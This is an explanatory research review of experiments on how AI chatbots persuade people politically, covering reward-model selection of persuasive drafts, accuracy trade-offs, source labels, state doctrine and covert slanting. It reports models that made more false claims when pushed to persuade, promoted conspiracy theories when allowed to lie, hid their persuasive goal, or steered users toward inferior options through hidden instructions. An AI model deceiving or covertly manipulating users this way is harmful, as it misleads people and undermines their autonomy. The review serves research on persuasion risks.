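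Model size mattered less than many people had feared. The two versions of GPT-4o were thought to be equally large, but they differed in persuasiveness by slightly more than the researchers predict a model would gain from a hundredfold increase in computing power. Among models that companies had trained in their own ways, size was not reliably related to persuasiveness.

Personal data mattered even less. Some models received the user's initial rating and her written reasons for it, and others were trained on data that also included her age, gender and party. No version added more than one point. A user reveals a good deal about herself by arguing back, so a profile may add little.

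Training a model on about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations did not make it more persuasive. Choosing among drafts worked much better. The researchers used 56,283 conversations with ratings from before and after to train a copy of GPT-4o as a reward model, which predicts from an unfinished conversation how much the user's view will change. In new conversations, the persuading model drafted at least 12 replies at every turn, the reward model scored them, and the user saw only the highest-scoring one.

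A rough formula shows where the gain comes from:

gain per reply = ρ · σ · E

σ is the standard deviation of the drafts' true effects on the user, ρ is the correlation between predicted and true effects, and E is how many standard deviations the best of several random drafts typically lies above the average. For normally distributed drafts, E is about 1.63 with 12 drafts and 1.87 with 20. Suppose that σ is 0.5 points and ρ is 0.4. Choosing among 12 drafts then adds about 0.33 points per reply, or 2.3 points over seven replies if the gains simply add up. Extra drafts soon add little, and choosing among them helps less when they are all similar. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that this similarity is why commercial models gained less.

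In the preprint, Hackenburg and colleagues report that the method raised the persuasive effect of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, by roughly 6 to 9 points, making it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. They conclude that people with few resources could build highly persuasive systems. But the reward model was itself a version of GPT-4o, so some of the small model's skill came from a large one. Anyone repeating the training would also need tens of thousands of conversations with honest ratings.

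### Candidates and campaign adverts

*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025), by Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, describes similar experiments around three elections. The participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025).

In the United States, more than 2,300 people took part about two months before the 2024 presidential election. *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026) reports that a model arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale. A model arguing for Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.51 points towards him, though Smithsonian Magazine's *Can chatting with an AI bot shift our political beliefs* puts the shift at more than 2 points. In Canada (1,530 people) and Poland (2,118), the models moved opposing voters by about 10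 points.

One plausible reason for the gap is that Americans already knew a great deal about Trump and Harris. In earlier experiments that Hackenburg and colleagues cite, voters were easier to persuade about candidates they knew less well. This explanation also fits a Massachusetts vote on legalising psychedelic drugs, where effects reached double digits too. But other differences between the countries could explain the gap, since the comparison covers only three elections.

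Chatbots can change how people rate a candidate more easily than how they vote. The American conversations seldom changed how anyone planned to vote. In Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, the political scientist Lisa Argyle says that the bot changes how warmly people feel about the opposing candidate but not how they view their own candidate.

The pro-Harris effect was still about four times that of traditional adverts in earlier elections, but comparisons across studies are risky because participants and settings differ. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) made the comparison within a single experiment. Its two experiments involved 19,145 Americans and seven models, which argued about a higher minimum wage or cheaper college tuition for illegal immigrants. The outcome was the share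 of people who took the model's side.

On tuition, a human advocate in a campaign video of 30 to 60 seconds raised that share by 13.5 percentage points, and the models raised it by 20.3. On the minimum wage, the models raised it by 13.6 points, compared with an estimated 5.9 for a human advocate. Chen and colleagues adjusted the human figure from an earlier study because a technical fault had replaced their video with a blank page. People also spent far longer with the models, with a median of seven exchanges and more than 600 words. The comparison is fair for a campaign deciding what to buy, but it doesn't show that a model makes a better argument than a person in the same amount of time.

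In the second experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the largest average effect, at 18.7 points, followed by GPT-5 and Gemini 3 at about 15 and Grok 4 at 11.8. The margins of error overlap heavily, although the order was the same on both issues.

### Whether facts do the persuading

In the *Science* study, telling models to give facts and evidence made them more persuasive than any of seven other instructions, including to tell stories or appeal to the user's moral values. Hackenburg and colleagues also counted the fact-checkable claims in each conversation. Each additional claim was associated with about 0.30 points more persuasion, and the number of claims explained 44 per cent of the variation in persuasion between the conditions they tested. This is a correlation, and an instruction that produces more claims may also change a conversation in other ways.

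*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared models with 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues, researched them for about eight hours and could win £1,000. They shifted people's views by 8.3 points, and the models shifted them by 4.6 points more. After practising against the AI, 43 returning debaters reached 9.7 points, still well below the AI.

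The researchers then made a model reply at the debaters' pace, with replies of 55 words instead of 294 that took 92 seconds instead of less than one. It made about 12 claims per conversation, down from about 37. Its persuasive effect fell by 4.2 points, and it was no longer more persuasive than the coached debaters. Participants' ratings of the strength of its arguments and of how much they had learned fell by nearly 12 points each, about twice as much as their ratings of feeling understood or enjoying the conversation.

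Length and speed also changed, so the drop can't be attributed to fewer claims alone. If fewer claims did explain all of it, each lost claim would account for about 0.17 points, less than the 0.30 in the *Science* study. Each extra claim may add less when there are already many.

In another approach, Lin and colleagues prevented a model from using facts, and it became far less persuasive. Chen and colleagues object that such a ban may make the model worse at conversation generally. *Just the Facts* (2026) partly answers this objection. Its experiment, on 1,290 people who believed a conspiracy theory, removed features of a successful debunking conversation one at a time. According to the abstract of an earlier version of the paper, a concise model still worked, and only a model that presented no counterevidence had no effect. Relevant evidence therefore seems to matter for such beliefs, but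 a large amount of it may not be necessary.

Chen and colleagues also report a contrary result. They compared the exact instruction that had worked best in the *Science* study with a plain request to persuade. The figures are percentage-point increases in the share of people taking the model's side.

| Model | Plain instruction | Instruction to use information |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 18.5 | 19.2 |
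| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 16.4 | 18.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 17.1 | 12.7 |
| Grok 4 (August 2025) | 14.8 | 15.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.4 | 20.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 15.9 | 13.6 |
| GPT-5 | 20.4 | 11.0 |
| Grok 4 (November 2025) | 10.4 | 13.7 |

The instruction did not increase the effect on average, and it cut GPT-5's effect by nearly half. Most of the other differences are small enough to be due to chance.

To find out why, Chen and colleagues had another model rate 4,790 conversations for ten strategies. Citing sources and numbers was not associated with persuasion. Urging the user to act, for example by phoning a representative, had the strongest association, and GPT-5 did this unusually often under the plain instruction. But a model may urge action only after the user has started to agree, in which case the urging is a result of the persuasion. The rating also measured how prominent sources and numbers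 were, not how many claims a reply made, so a reply with twenty unsourced assertions would score low.

Most likely, substantive claims help a model persuade, but instructing it to supply them does not reliably make it more persuasive. Counting the claims in these conversations would show whether the instruction failed to produce more of them or the extra claims failed to persuade.

### Accuracy falls as persuasion rises

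A fact-checking model, whose ratings agreed well with those of professionals, judged 81 per cent of the claims made by the models in the *Science* study to be more accurate than not. Inaccurate claims were more common in the most persuasive conditions. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use information, 62 per cent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions.

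Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated the effect of combining the most persuasive model, instruction and training. Opinion would move by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.1 among people who initially disagreed. The model would make about 22 claims per conversation, 30 per cent of them inaccurate. In the average condition, models made fewer than 6 claims, and 16 per cent were inaccurate.

False claims seem to be a by-product of this volume. David Rand, who worked on both the *Science* and the election studies, explains in Science News that a model asked for enough facts eventually runs out of good ones. In an additional condition, the researchers told one model to make up information, and it produced slightly more falsehoods but was no more persuasive, which supports his explanation.

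Falsehoods did not make the models less persuasive either. In the debater experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.05 between the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate and participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up. Participants also felt they had learned as much from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones.

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had models argue for or against a conspiracy theory with 3,996 Americans who were uncertain about it. Models allowed to lie could substantially raise belief as well as lower it. Participants rated the models that promoted the theory as more informative. Debunking produced more of the very large changes in belief, and a later correction could undo the effect of the promotion. Instructing models to give only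 accurate information made their promotion much less effective, and GPT-5.2 almost entirely refused to promote the theories. The operator of a doctrine-tuned assistant could leave out these safeguards.

### How long one conversation lasts

In the *Science* study, 36 to 42 per cent of GPT-4o's initial effect remained after a month. Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, put the figure at roughly a third for the American election experiment.

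The longest follow-up comes from the debater experiments. Five to ten months after the conversation, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95 per cent interval 0.4 to 3.3), and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Hackenburg and colleagues argue that people who had only wanted to please the researchers would be unlikely to still be doing so months later. That is reasonable, but it applies only to the 1.9 points that remained. The 11-point drop could reflect forgetting, politeness that wore off or arguments from other people, and the follow-up can't separate these explanations.

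If ratings had an SD of 25 points, 1.9 points would be just under 0.08 SD, less than a third of the new Chinese textbooks' effect on trust in officials. But students used those textbooks for three years, while a typical conversation in the debater experiments lasted 14 minutes. No one has shown that repeating such conversations for three years would produce a similar effect to the textbooks.

Beliefs in conspiracy theories may recover more slowly. *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) found that a debunking conversation reduced belief by about 20 per cent, and that the reduction did not fade over two months. Such a belief often rests on particular pieces of evidence, so a person who has seen them refuted may have little reason to return to it, whereas people hear new arguments about immigration or taxes every week. However, *The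 Promise and Limits of Conversational Agents for Misinformation Correction*, a review of 15 randomised experiments, describes the findings on chatbots that correct misinformation as fragmented.

Selecting only believers can also exaggerate these effects. *Just the Facts* admitted only people who rated their conspiracy theory in the upper half of the scale. Their initial ratings had a standard deviation of 15.6, compared with 24.6 after the main debunking conversation, so the same shift looks nearly 60 per cent larger when divided by the initial figure. People selected for a high first rating also tend to give a somewhat lower second rating even if nobody argues with them, so such studies need a control group.

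### From opinions to actions

Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, asked 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and voting reform. To sign, people had to enter their name and email address on a website and agree to receive updates from the campaign. A conversation with a model raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. The models were told not to reveal that they were trying to persuade, although the conversation was plainly about the petition.

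The versions of the model that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. The correlation between opinion change and signatures was 0.05 across 15 conditions in the first experiment and 0.18 across eight strategies in the second. With so few conditions, these estimates are very imprecise, and both are compatible with a true correlation of 0.5.

The comparison of strategies is firmer evidence that changing opinions is different from getting people to act. Giving information about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions but the worst of eight ways to get a signature, at 16.2 points, compared with 23.7 for a model free to combine all the strategies. Opinions changed mostly among people who had not supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who already did. An assistant could therefore get its sponsor's supporters to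 do more while converting very few opponents.

The result was similar for donations. In the debater project's last experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a conversation about something else, professional fundraisers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence and Claude Opus 4.6 raised it by 21.3 pence. When the researchers gave participants another chance to donate about four and a half months later, neither the fundraisers nor Claude had a detectable effect.

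### What carries over to official doctrine

Doctrine about a government's record suits this method well. These models supply many specific claims, such as that the province rebuilt 4,000 homes after a flood, and a state has plenty of such claims to offer. The Chinese textbooks used similar material in their sections on village elections. Listeners have difficulty telling true claims from false ones, which would help a sponsor whose statistics overstate its record.

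Praise of a leader is less suited to persuasion through conversation. Vargiu and Nai report that conversations about a candidate's policies persuaded people more than conversations about the candidate's personality. Slogans and refusals contain hardly any claims, and an assistant that has to repeat approved phrases can't adapt its answer to the user's objection.

Models have less scope to change beliefs when they argue for doctrine people already know. For the first part of the *Science* study, Hackenburg and colleagues chose positions with moderate public support, so that ratings had room to move. Where nine people in ten already say they trust the government, ratings have little room to rise. The users who disagree have probably also heard the official arguments many times, as the Chinese public had with foreign aid.

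Arguments can weaken even a belief that is part of someone's identity. Rabb, Levontin and colleagues assigned 1,224 Americans who believed an antisemitic conspiracy theory either to discuss it with a model or to one of two control groups. The debunking conversation substantially reduced their belief. But weakening a belief with counterevidence differs from instilling one, and much doctrine, such as the claim that a party embodies the will of the people, has no decisive evidence for or against it.

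The participants could also disagree with the model without consequences, since they were paid volunteers talking about politics in a democracy. A user who thinks somebody may read her conversation has reason to keep her objections to herself, so the assistant can't answer them. She might also misreport her views in the final rating (preference falsification).

In these experiments, researchers counted the claims that models made but not the facts they left out, so the results cover persuasion by argument and not by omission. The effects on opinion also provide little evidence about signalling, because no participant had reason to think that the model spoke for a powerful state.

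The training results suggest that doctrine-tuned assistants may currently be less persuasive than they could be. Training a model on the leader's speeches teaches it what to say, but in the *Science* study even training on conversations that had persuaded people did not make models more persuasive. Selecting replies by their predicted effect did make them more persuasive, but the reward model that predicted the effect had learned from ratings that participants could give without fear. If a government collected such ratings from cautious citizens, its reward model would learn to pick the replies that lead people to say they agree. The assistant might become very good at getting people to agree publicly, while the government learned little about what they believed.

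## What happens when users distrust the chatbot's source

Participants in most of these experiments had no particular reason to think the model served a sponsor's interests, but users of a doctrine-tuned assistant often do. An app from a state news agency carries its sponsor's name, and DeepSeek's users abroad can easily find out that it is Chinese. If knowing the source made people discount what they read, a sponsor would gain little from an assistant that everyone recognised as its own.

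Psychologists use the term source credibility for how competent and honest an audience thinks a speaker is. A small calculation shows when it should matter. Suppose a student thinks it equally likely that her provincial government handled the floods well or badly, and an assistant tells her that it did well. An honest assistant would get this right nine times in ten, while a doctrine-tuned one would praise the government in any case. If q is the probability she gives to the assistant being honest, she should now believe that the government did well with probability

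(1 − 0.1q) / (2 − q)

If a user is sure that the assistant is honest, it raises her confidence in a claim from 50 to 90 per cent. If she thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that it is honest, her confidence rises to 77 per cent, and if she thinks the chance is 50 per cent, it rises to 63. If she is sure that the assistant is dishonest, her confidence stays at 50. So if her doubts about its honesty rise from 20 to 50 per cent, the assistant moves her by 13 percentage points instead of 27.

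Learning who built the assistant affects this calculation only if it changes q, the chance that the assistant would have said something else if the facts had been different. The calculation also applies only when the user has nothing but the assistant's word to go on. If the assistant gives reasons she can check for herself, its honesty matters less.

### Telling people that the model favours the other party

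DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, tested what happens when people hear that a chatbot is politically biased. In December 2025 and January 2026, 2,144 Americans talked with ChatGPT for three rounds about an economic belief that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. The researchers told the model to win each person over to the economists' view without making anything up. Before the conversation, each person saw one of four screens, chosen at random:

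- a blank screen, for the control group;
- a neutral notice that AI systems may be biased despite efforts to balance them, and that people should treat them as helpful tools and not as the last word;
- a statement that the model's training data leaned towards the other party, so that Republicans read about a liberal skew and Democrats about a right-wing one;
- the same statement with true details about Sam Altman, the head of ChatGPT's maker, OpenAI. Republicans read that he had once compared Donald Trump to Hitler and had donated to Democrats, and Democrats read that he had given a million dollars to Trump's inaugural fund. A photograph showed him with a politician from the other party.

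In the control group, agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.20 on a scale from 0 to 4. Reading about the training data reduced that drop by 23 per cent, to 0.93. Reading about Altman as well reduced it by 28 per cent (95 per cent interval 16 to 40), to 0.86. The neutral notice made almost no difference.

Nearly three-quarters of the change remained even with the strongest message. The share of people who gave up their belief completely fell from 34.4 to 22.1 per cent. All four groups had a persuasive conversation, so part of the change in each may be the usual drift of strong answers towards the middle. A warning would not affect that drift, so the strongest message may have removed more than 28 per cent of the actual persuasion.

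DiGiuseppe and Robison found no significant difference in the effect between Democrats and Republicans, or by strength of partisanship, trust in AI, or knowledge of the topic. These comparisons are much less precise than the main result, so they could have missed moderate differences.

People who had seen the strongest message wrote more to the model and argued with it more. DiGiuseppe and Robison attribute this to partisan loyalty, but anyone who has just heard that a source is slanted has reason to test its arguments harder, whatever their loyalties.

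### One model with an American and a Chinese name

In April 2026, Liu, Hinrichs and Kunst had 403 Americans debate a chatbot (*The persuasive power of large language models*, 2026). Half read that it was "DiscoveryAI", a new chatbot from an American company, and half that it was "ZhengheAI", a new chatbot from a Chinese one. Both were OpenAI's GPT-4o, which argued against each person's initial position for three rounds. The topic was either whether some government surveillance is necessary for national security or whether social media makes people stupid.

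Before the conversation, participants trusted the Chinese model's benevolence and integrity less, by about 0.26 SD, but thought it just as competent. Afterwards, they had moved 10.4 points towards the AI's position on a 0 to 100 scale, and the Chinese label made no significant difference to that shift.

An equivalence test is a stricter check on a null result because it requires evidence that any true difference is small. Researchers choose a margin, then test whether the data rule out a difference larger than that in either direction. Liu and colleagues chose a margin of 0.28 SD, the smallest effect their study was designed to detect, and ruled out anything larger (p = 0.037).

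That margin is fairly wide. The reported statistics imply that individual shifts had an SD of about 18 points, so 0.28 SD is about 5 points, nearly half the average shift. So the Chinese label did not cut persuasion by much more than half. But a cut of 28 per cent, like the one in DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment, would be only about 3 points, and a study of this size had little more than a one-in-three chance of detecting it. Liu and colleagues also report a Bayes factor of 12, meaning that the data were 12 times more likely if the label had no effect than under the alternative hypothesis. But that alternative covers a broad range of effects, most of them far larger than 3 points, so the Bayes factor doesn't rule out a 3-point cut either.

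The transcripts are stronger evidence that the label did little. Another model, which did not know the labels, rated how far each message agreed with the assigned statement. Participants moved towards the AI's side by about 9.3 points per round, and the Chinese label slowed them by at most about 1.3 points, based on the 95 per cent interval. Only 10 of the 1,209 messages disparaged the AI or its origin. However, these ratings were only modestly related to the change people reported afterwards, and someone can concede a point without changing her mind.

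Inattention can't explain the result, because the researchers excluded 40 people who forgot the model's name or country. But these exclusions may have made the two groups less comparable. The final sample had 222 people in the Chinese group and 181 in the American one, perhaps because a foreign origin is easier to remember.

The label was also mild. The introduction described the model as a state-of-the-art product of Chinese innovation and did not mention the Chinese government or suggest that the model might be biased.

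### Warning people about the model's motives

*A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) tested a very short lesson about AI on 3,208 Americans in two experiments. The lesson explained that language models can sound confident but make unintended mistakes, can be prompted to persuade or manipulate, and may emphasise one side of an issue. Participants then talked with a model that argued against their view on housing policy or on one of 15 other political questions.

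The lesson reduced the change in people's attitudes by 48 per cent (95 per cent interval 37 to 60). On the original scale from 0 to 100, the reduction was 2.06 points, about a quarter of the average change of 8.42 points among people who had not seen the lesson. The two calculations weight the issues differently, so the lesson may not halve the change on issues where people's attitudes change a lot.

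In the second experiment, some people also learned which side the model would take, but this had no detectable extra effect. General trust in generative AI fell by less than one point out of 100, which could be chance. In DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment, however, the strongest partisan message did lower trust in chatbots slightly. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), a 15-minute exercise in which people played the part of a model in training also made them harder to persuade. Neither their trust in AI nor how well they thought they understood it explained the effect.

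In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) compared the effect of telling people that a chatbot is an AI with the effect of also telling them its purpose. They had 1,500 adults in Britain talk with a model that argued for a policy on behalf of a campaign. Opinions moved by 12.6 points out of 100 in the group that saw no label, and by 13.1 points in the group that saw a prominent "AI-generated" label modelled on the European Union's. In a third group, which saw the same label and the model's actual instructions, including the instruction to hide its goal, opinions moved by 6.3 points.

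People learned almost nothing new from the plain label, since 98 to 99 per cent of every group knew they were talking to an AI. They did learn something new from the instructions, and those who had read them argued back more, judged the campaign's methods less acceptable and supported heavier penalties for the campaign. The field experiment *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) likewise predicts a consumer backlash against companies that persuade openly.

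### Influencers and state media on TikTok

A government can also avoid distrust by letting someone else deliver its message. *Foreign influencer operations* (Incerti, Elkobi and Mattingly, 2026) tests whether independent creators improve China's image more than its state broadcasters do. The researchers built a copy of TikTok, which more than 8,500 Americans used for four minutes. Some feeds contained real videos by influencers who praise China, some contained real clips from Chinese state media, and others contained neither. Most participants could skip any video, but a fifth had to watch whatever came up.

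| Feed | Could skip videos | Had to watch |
|---|---|---|
| Influencers | +0.21 | +0.17 |
| State media | −0.09 | −0.09 (could be chance) |

The figures are changes in favourability towards China on a four-point scale, compared with feeds that contained neither kind of video. State media clips also upset viewers, much as crude slogans had worsened Chinese respondents' opinion of their own government. People who were free to skip still watched about as much of each state clip as of each influencer's video, on average 27 per cent and 28 per cent.

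The feeds differed in content as well as source. The most effective influencer videos tended to show modern cities, fast trains and electric cars, while many of the least effective state clips criticised the United States or displayed Chinese military power. Incerti and colleagues accept that their experiment cannot separate the effect of the messenger from that of the message. They also told all participants beforehand that they might see material from the Chinese government. The influencers' videos were still effective, although the notice did not specify which videos it applied to.

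Other evidence suggests that messages from an official source can still persuade people. *Chinese State Media Persuades a Global Audience* (2025), an earlier experiment by Mattingly, Incerti and others, showed real messages from the Chinese and American governments to people in 19 countries. The Chinese messages raised support for China's political and economic model. Stanford SCCEI's *Can China Sell the “China Model” to a Global Audience?* notes that this material typically presents the government as competent and responsive. That is closer to what the influencers showed than to a complaint about American tariffs.

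Carter and Carter (2021) argue in *Questioning More*, a study of the Russian broadcaster RT, that foreign propaganda changes beliefs about foreign affairs more easily than beliefs about conditions at home. Viewers abroad can seldom check claims about foreign affairs for themselves.

None of the videos affected whether people signed a petition that condemned the Chinese government over the 1989 Tiananmen crackdown.

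### Why the national label did so little

The chatbot experiments fit together better when the messages are listed by what they told people.

| What people learned beforehand | Experiment | Effect on persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems may be biased despite efforts to correct this | DiGiuseppe and Robison | None detected |
| They are talking to an AI | Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | None detected |
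| A Chinese company made the model | Liu and colleagues | None detected |
| The training data favour the other party | DiGiuseppe and Robison | 23 per cent lower |
| The same, with details about Altman | DiGiuseppe and Robison | 28 per cent lower |
| Models can be told to persuade or manipulate | Orchinik and Rand | 46 per cent lower |
| This model has instructions to persuade them | Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | About 50 per cent lower |

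The messages that worked give people a reason to think the speaker may be pushing one side, while those with no detectable effect either identify the speaker or admit to unintended error. The percentages come from different issues and models, so their order means little, but this split supports the explanation that people don't take a national label as an accusation of bias. In the earlier calculation, hearing that a model is Chinese need not change q when the subject is social media.

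The British experiment is the best evidence for this because it compared a label with a disclosure of intent and kept everything else the same. The parallel is imperfect because British participants already knew they were talking to an AI, whereas the Chinese origin of "ZhengheAI" was new information. No experiment here has compared "a Chinese company made this model" with "the Chinese government told this model to defend its record".

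Liu and colleagues also suggest that the difference from DiGiuseppe and Robison's result may arise because Americans feel less immediate hostility to China than to the opposing party. But hostility does not seem necessary. Orchinik and Rand's lesson named no rival group, and the partisan messages did not work detectably better on people who disliked the other party most.

The choice of topics may also explain the result. China has no obvious stake in whether Americans think social media makes people stupid. If the model had argued that Taiwan belongs to China, users who knew it was Chinese might have suspected bias without being told to. The TikTok results are compatible with this, since several of the worst-performing state clips defended China in a dispute with the United States. However, the influencers' videos succeeded even though they also served China's interests.

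Testing this would require an experiment that varied the label and the topic separately. Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026), in *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, used a similar design with 1,983 Americans, varying a chatbot's party and policy position independently. Participants' own positions did not differ detectably between the four combinations. If a Chinese label cut persuasion by 3 points on Taiwan and not at all on social media, researchers would need about 1,200 people in each of four groups to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference.

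A third possibility is that people mainly judge the arguments themselves. This would explain why so much of the persuasive effect remains. Liu and colleagues' participants found the two models about equally objective after talking to them, and the British participants still moved by 6 points after reading the model's instructions. But this can't be the whole explanation. All participants in each experiment faced the same model with the same task, yet what they had read beforehand changed the outcome in three of the four experiments.

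The evidence therefore favours the first explanation for why some messages work and others don't, but the second is untested. Putting a "made in China" notice on a doctrine-tuned assistant would probably protect users much less than showing them its instructions, which the sponsor has no reason to publish.

Warnings also have a drawback. DiGiuseppe and Robison's model had instructions to be truthful and to correct mistakes, so their warnings made people less receptive to views that most economists would endorse. These results don't show that a warned person becomes better at telling a fair argument from a slanted one. A government could use the same method to protect its own doctrine by telling citizens that foreign assistants have orders to mislead them.

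### Users who live under the sponsor

As in the earlier persuasion experiments, nobody in these chatbot experiments faced a penalty for disagreeing with the model or whoever was behind it. Warned participants wrote more counterarguments. If arguing back helped protect them from being persuaded, a user in Beijing who keeps her objections to herself has less of that protection.

An official connection makes an assistant more credible to some users. Huang, Jia and Pan (2026), in *Institutional Trust and the Domestic AI Advantage*, surveyed 405 people in mainland China who had used both Chinese and foreign assistants. Respondents rated their emotional trust in each assistant, such as their willingness to confide in it, on a scale from 1 to 5. DeepSeek averaged 3.44 and ChatGPT 3.18. The gap was 0.43 points among people with high trust in the government's handling of AI and 0.09 among those with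 low trust.

The survey measured trust, not persuasion, and many respondents were students. Huang and colleagues interpret the pattern as confidence in the state carrying over to a domestic product. Preference falsification could also explain some of it, since respondents who praise the government out of caution have the same reason to praise a Chinese assistant.

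## An eight-week field experiment with a hidden slant

In May 2025, people who asked xAI's chatbot Grok about baseball, video games or the renaming of a streaming service got replies about "white genocide" in South Africa. The computer scientist Jen Golbeck sent it a photograph from a dog show, asked "is this true?" and received a paragraph about attacks on white farmers. According to Newsday (2025), xAI said that an employee had changed the chatbot's instructions without authorisation. The replies stopped within about a day, and xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts and review future changes to them.

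Users noticed because the claim had nothing to do with their questions, and Golbeck suspected a fixed instruction because the replies all made nearly the same points. A change in how a chatbot answers political questions is much harder to notice, because a single answer doesn't reveal it. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers* describes how the newspaper later put 41 political questions to versions of Grok that it had recreated from old system prompts. By 11 July, the answers to more than half the questions had moved to the right, while about a third, mostly on social issues, had moved to the left, according to FlowingData (2025).

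Covert persuasion could also be subtler than Grok's outburst. In Science News, the psychologist Jacob Teeny imagines a chatbot telling someone who asks about dinner that the dish is Kamala Harris's favourite. Most persuasion experiments so far can't show whether such asides work, because participants had agreed to discuss the subject on which the model was meant to persuade them.

### Partisan models in short decision tasks

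In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) had 299 Americans, half Democrats and half Republicans, openly discuss political subjects with a chatbot, without telling them it might be biased. The chatbot was GPT-3.5 with hidden instructions to answer as a liberal, as a conservative or neutrally. In one task, participants used it to learn about obscure topics, such as covenant marriage, a form of marriage that is harder to dissolve. In the other, they played a mayor dividing leftover money among education, welfare, public safety and veterans' services. They showed the chatbot their plan, discussed it and then revised it.

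Democrats who consulted the conservative version cut education's share of the budget by 5.7 percentage points and raised veterans' services' share by 5.5 points. Republicans who consulted the liberal version raised education's share by 5.0 points and cut public safety's by 6.6. All four changes differed significantly from those made by people who used the neutral version.

On the obscure topics, the conservative version lowered support for liberal positions in both parties. The liberal version did not raise it, apparently because the neutral version had already moved people toward those positions. A control chatbot can therefore have its own slant, which makes some effects look smaller.

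The three versions used much the same persuasive techniques but emphasised different considerations. For example, the conservative version's answers focused more on security, and the liberal version's more on investing in a fairer society. About four in five participants began the first task by asking what the topic was. They were using the chatbot as a reference work, so what it included or left out could influence them.

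Of the people who used a partisan version, 54 per cent correctly said afterwards that it was biased. Their views had shifted about as much as those of people who had not noticed. Fisher and colleagues caution that this comparison is small and not randomised, and people whose views the chatbot changed a lot may have been more likely to notice the bias.

Hidden steering can have an even larger effect on personal decisions. Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, studied 233 people who consulted an AI advisor about purchases, such as a fitness tracker, or emotional problems, such as a fight with a friend. Some advisors had a hidden objective to promote an inferior option. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) reports that these advisors increased people's preference for the inferior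 options by as much as 38 percentage points for purchases and 20 for emotional problems. At least three-quarters of participants still called those advisors helpful.

In both studies, participants had to consult the model about the topic it was slanted on, which guaranteed exposure to the slant. Both studies also measured the effects from answers participants gave right after the conversation.

### A hidden instruction in an everyday assistant

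In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla let users choose what to talk about. They emailed nearly five million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, and 4,423 enrolled to use a chatbot platform the researchers had built. Much like a commercial assistant, it offered web search, voice and file uploads. It ran on DeepSeek V3.2 or, if the user preferred, Claude Sonnet 5. Users could import their preferences from another assistant in a document.

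For the first four weeks, participants got used to the platform through paid tasks such as planning a trip. Their average trust in it rose from 3.27 to 3.42 out of 5. In August 2026, the researchers then randomly assigned 3,160 active users to three groups:

- 1,422 people used an assistant with hidden instructions to argue against their own view of universal basic income (UBI), a regular cash payment to everyone without conditions. People who were neutral got a side at random.
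- 1,106 people used the same assistant without those instructions.
- 632 people also used it without the instructions, but had one overtly persuasive conversation about UBI in the final survey, eight weeks later.

The hidden instructions allowed the assistant to bring up UBI only if the conversation had already touched on a subject such as jobs, taxes or automation, and then only once, in a sentence or two. Another model checked each mention and deleted closing paragraphs where the mention looked forced. Every participant received $4 for each week in which they had at least ten conversations, on any subject.

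Velez and colleagues picked UBI because they expected it to be an easy case. Many Americans have no firm opinion on it, it has supporters in both parties, and it relates to everyday subjects such as work and personal finances. AI companies could also plausibly want to promote it as a response to jobs lost to AI.

The table shows the shifts towards the side the model argued for, compared with people who had heard no such arguments. The brackets contain 95 per cent confidence intervals.

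| Outcome | Eight weeks of hidden slant | One overt conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Attitude to UBI, three questions (SD) | 0.034 (0.000 to 0.069) | 0.36 (0.31 to 0.41) |
| The same, in points on a five-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Backing or rejecting $1,500 a month, as a yes-or-no item (percentage points) | 1 (−1.6 to 3.7) | 21 (16.9 to 24.9) |

The single conversation moved people about ten times as far as eight weeks with the slanted assistant. The effect of the hidden slant is statistically significant in the preregistered one-sided test, but its interval just touches zero. The result is strong evidence that any effect was small, since even the top of the interval is less than a fifth of the effect of the overt conversation, but only weak evidence that there was an effect at all. The weekly surveys also did not show an effect building up over time.

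The models could shift opinion more than they did in the field experiment. In a separate test with 1,000 people, one open conversation about UBI moved opinion by 0.56 SD with DeepSeek and 0.82 SD with Claude.

### How rarely the argument came up

The researchers had expected almost everyone in the slanted group to encounter at least one mention of UBI, but after five weeks only a third had. They then added an economics story to the platform's daily news digest and suggested economic topics on its home page for all three groups. By the end, that share had risen to 60 per cent. The researchers estimate that reaching it without these additions would have taken another 11 weeks.

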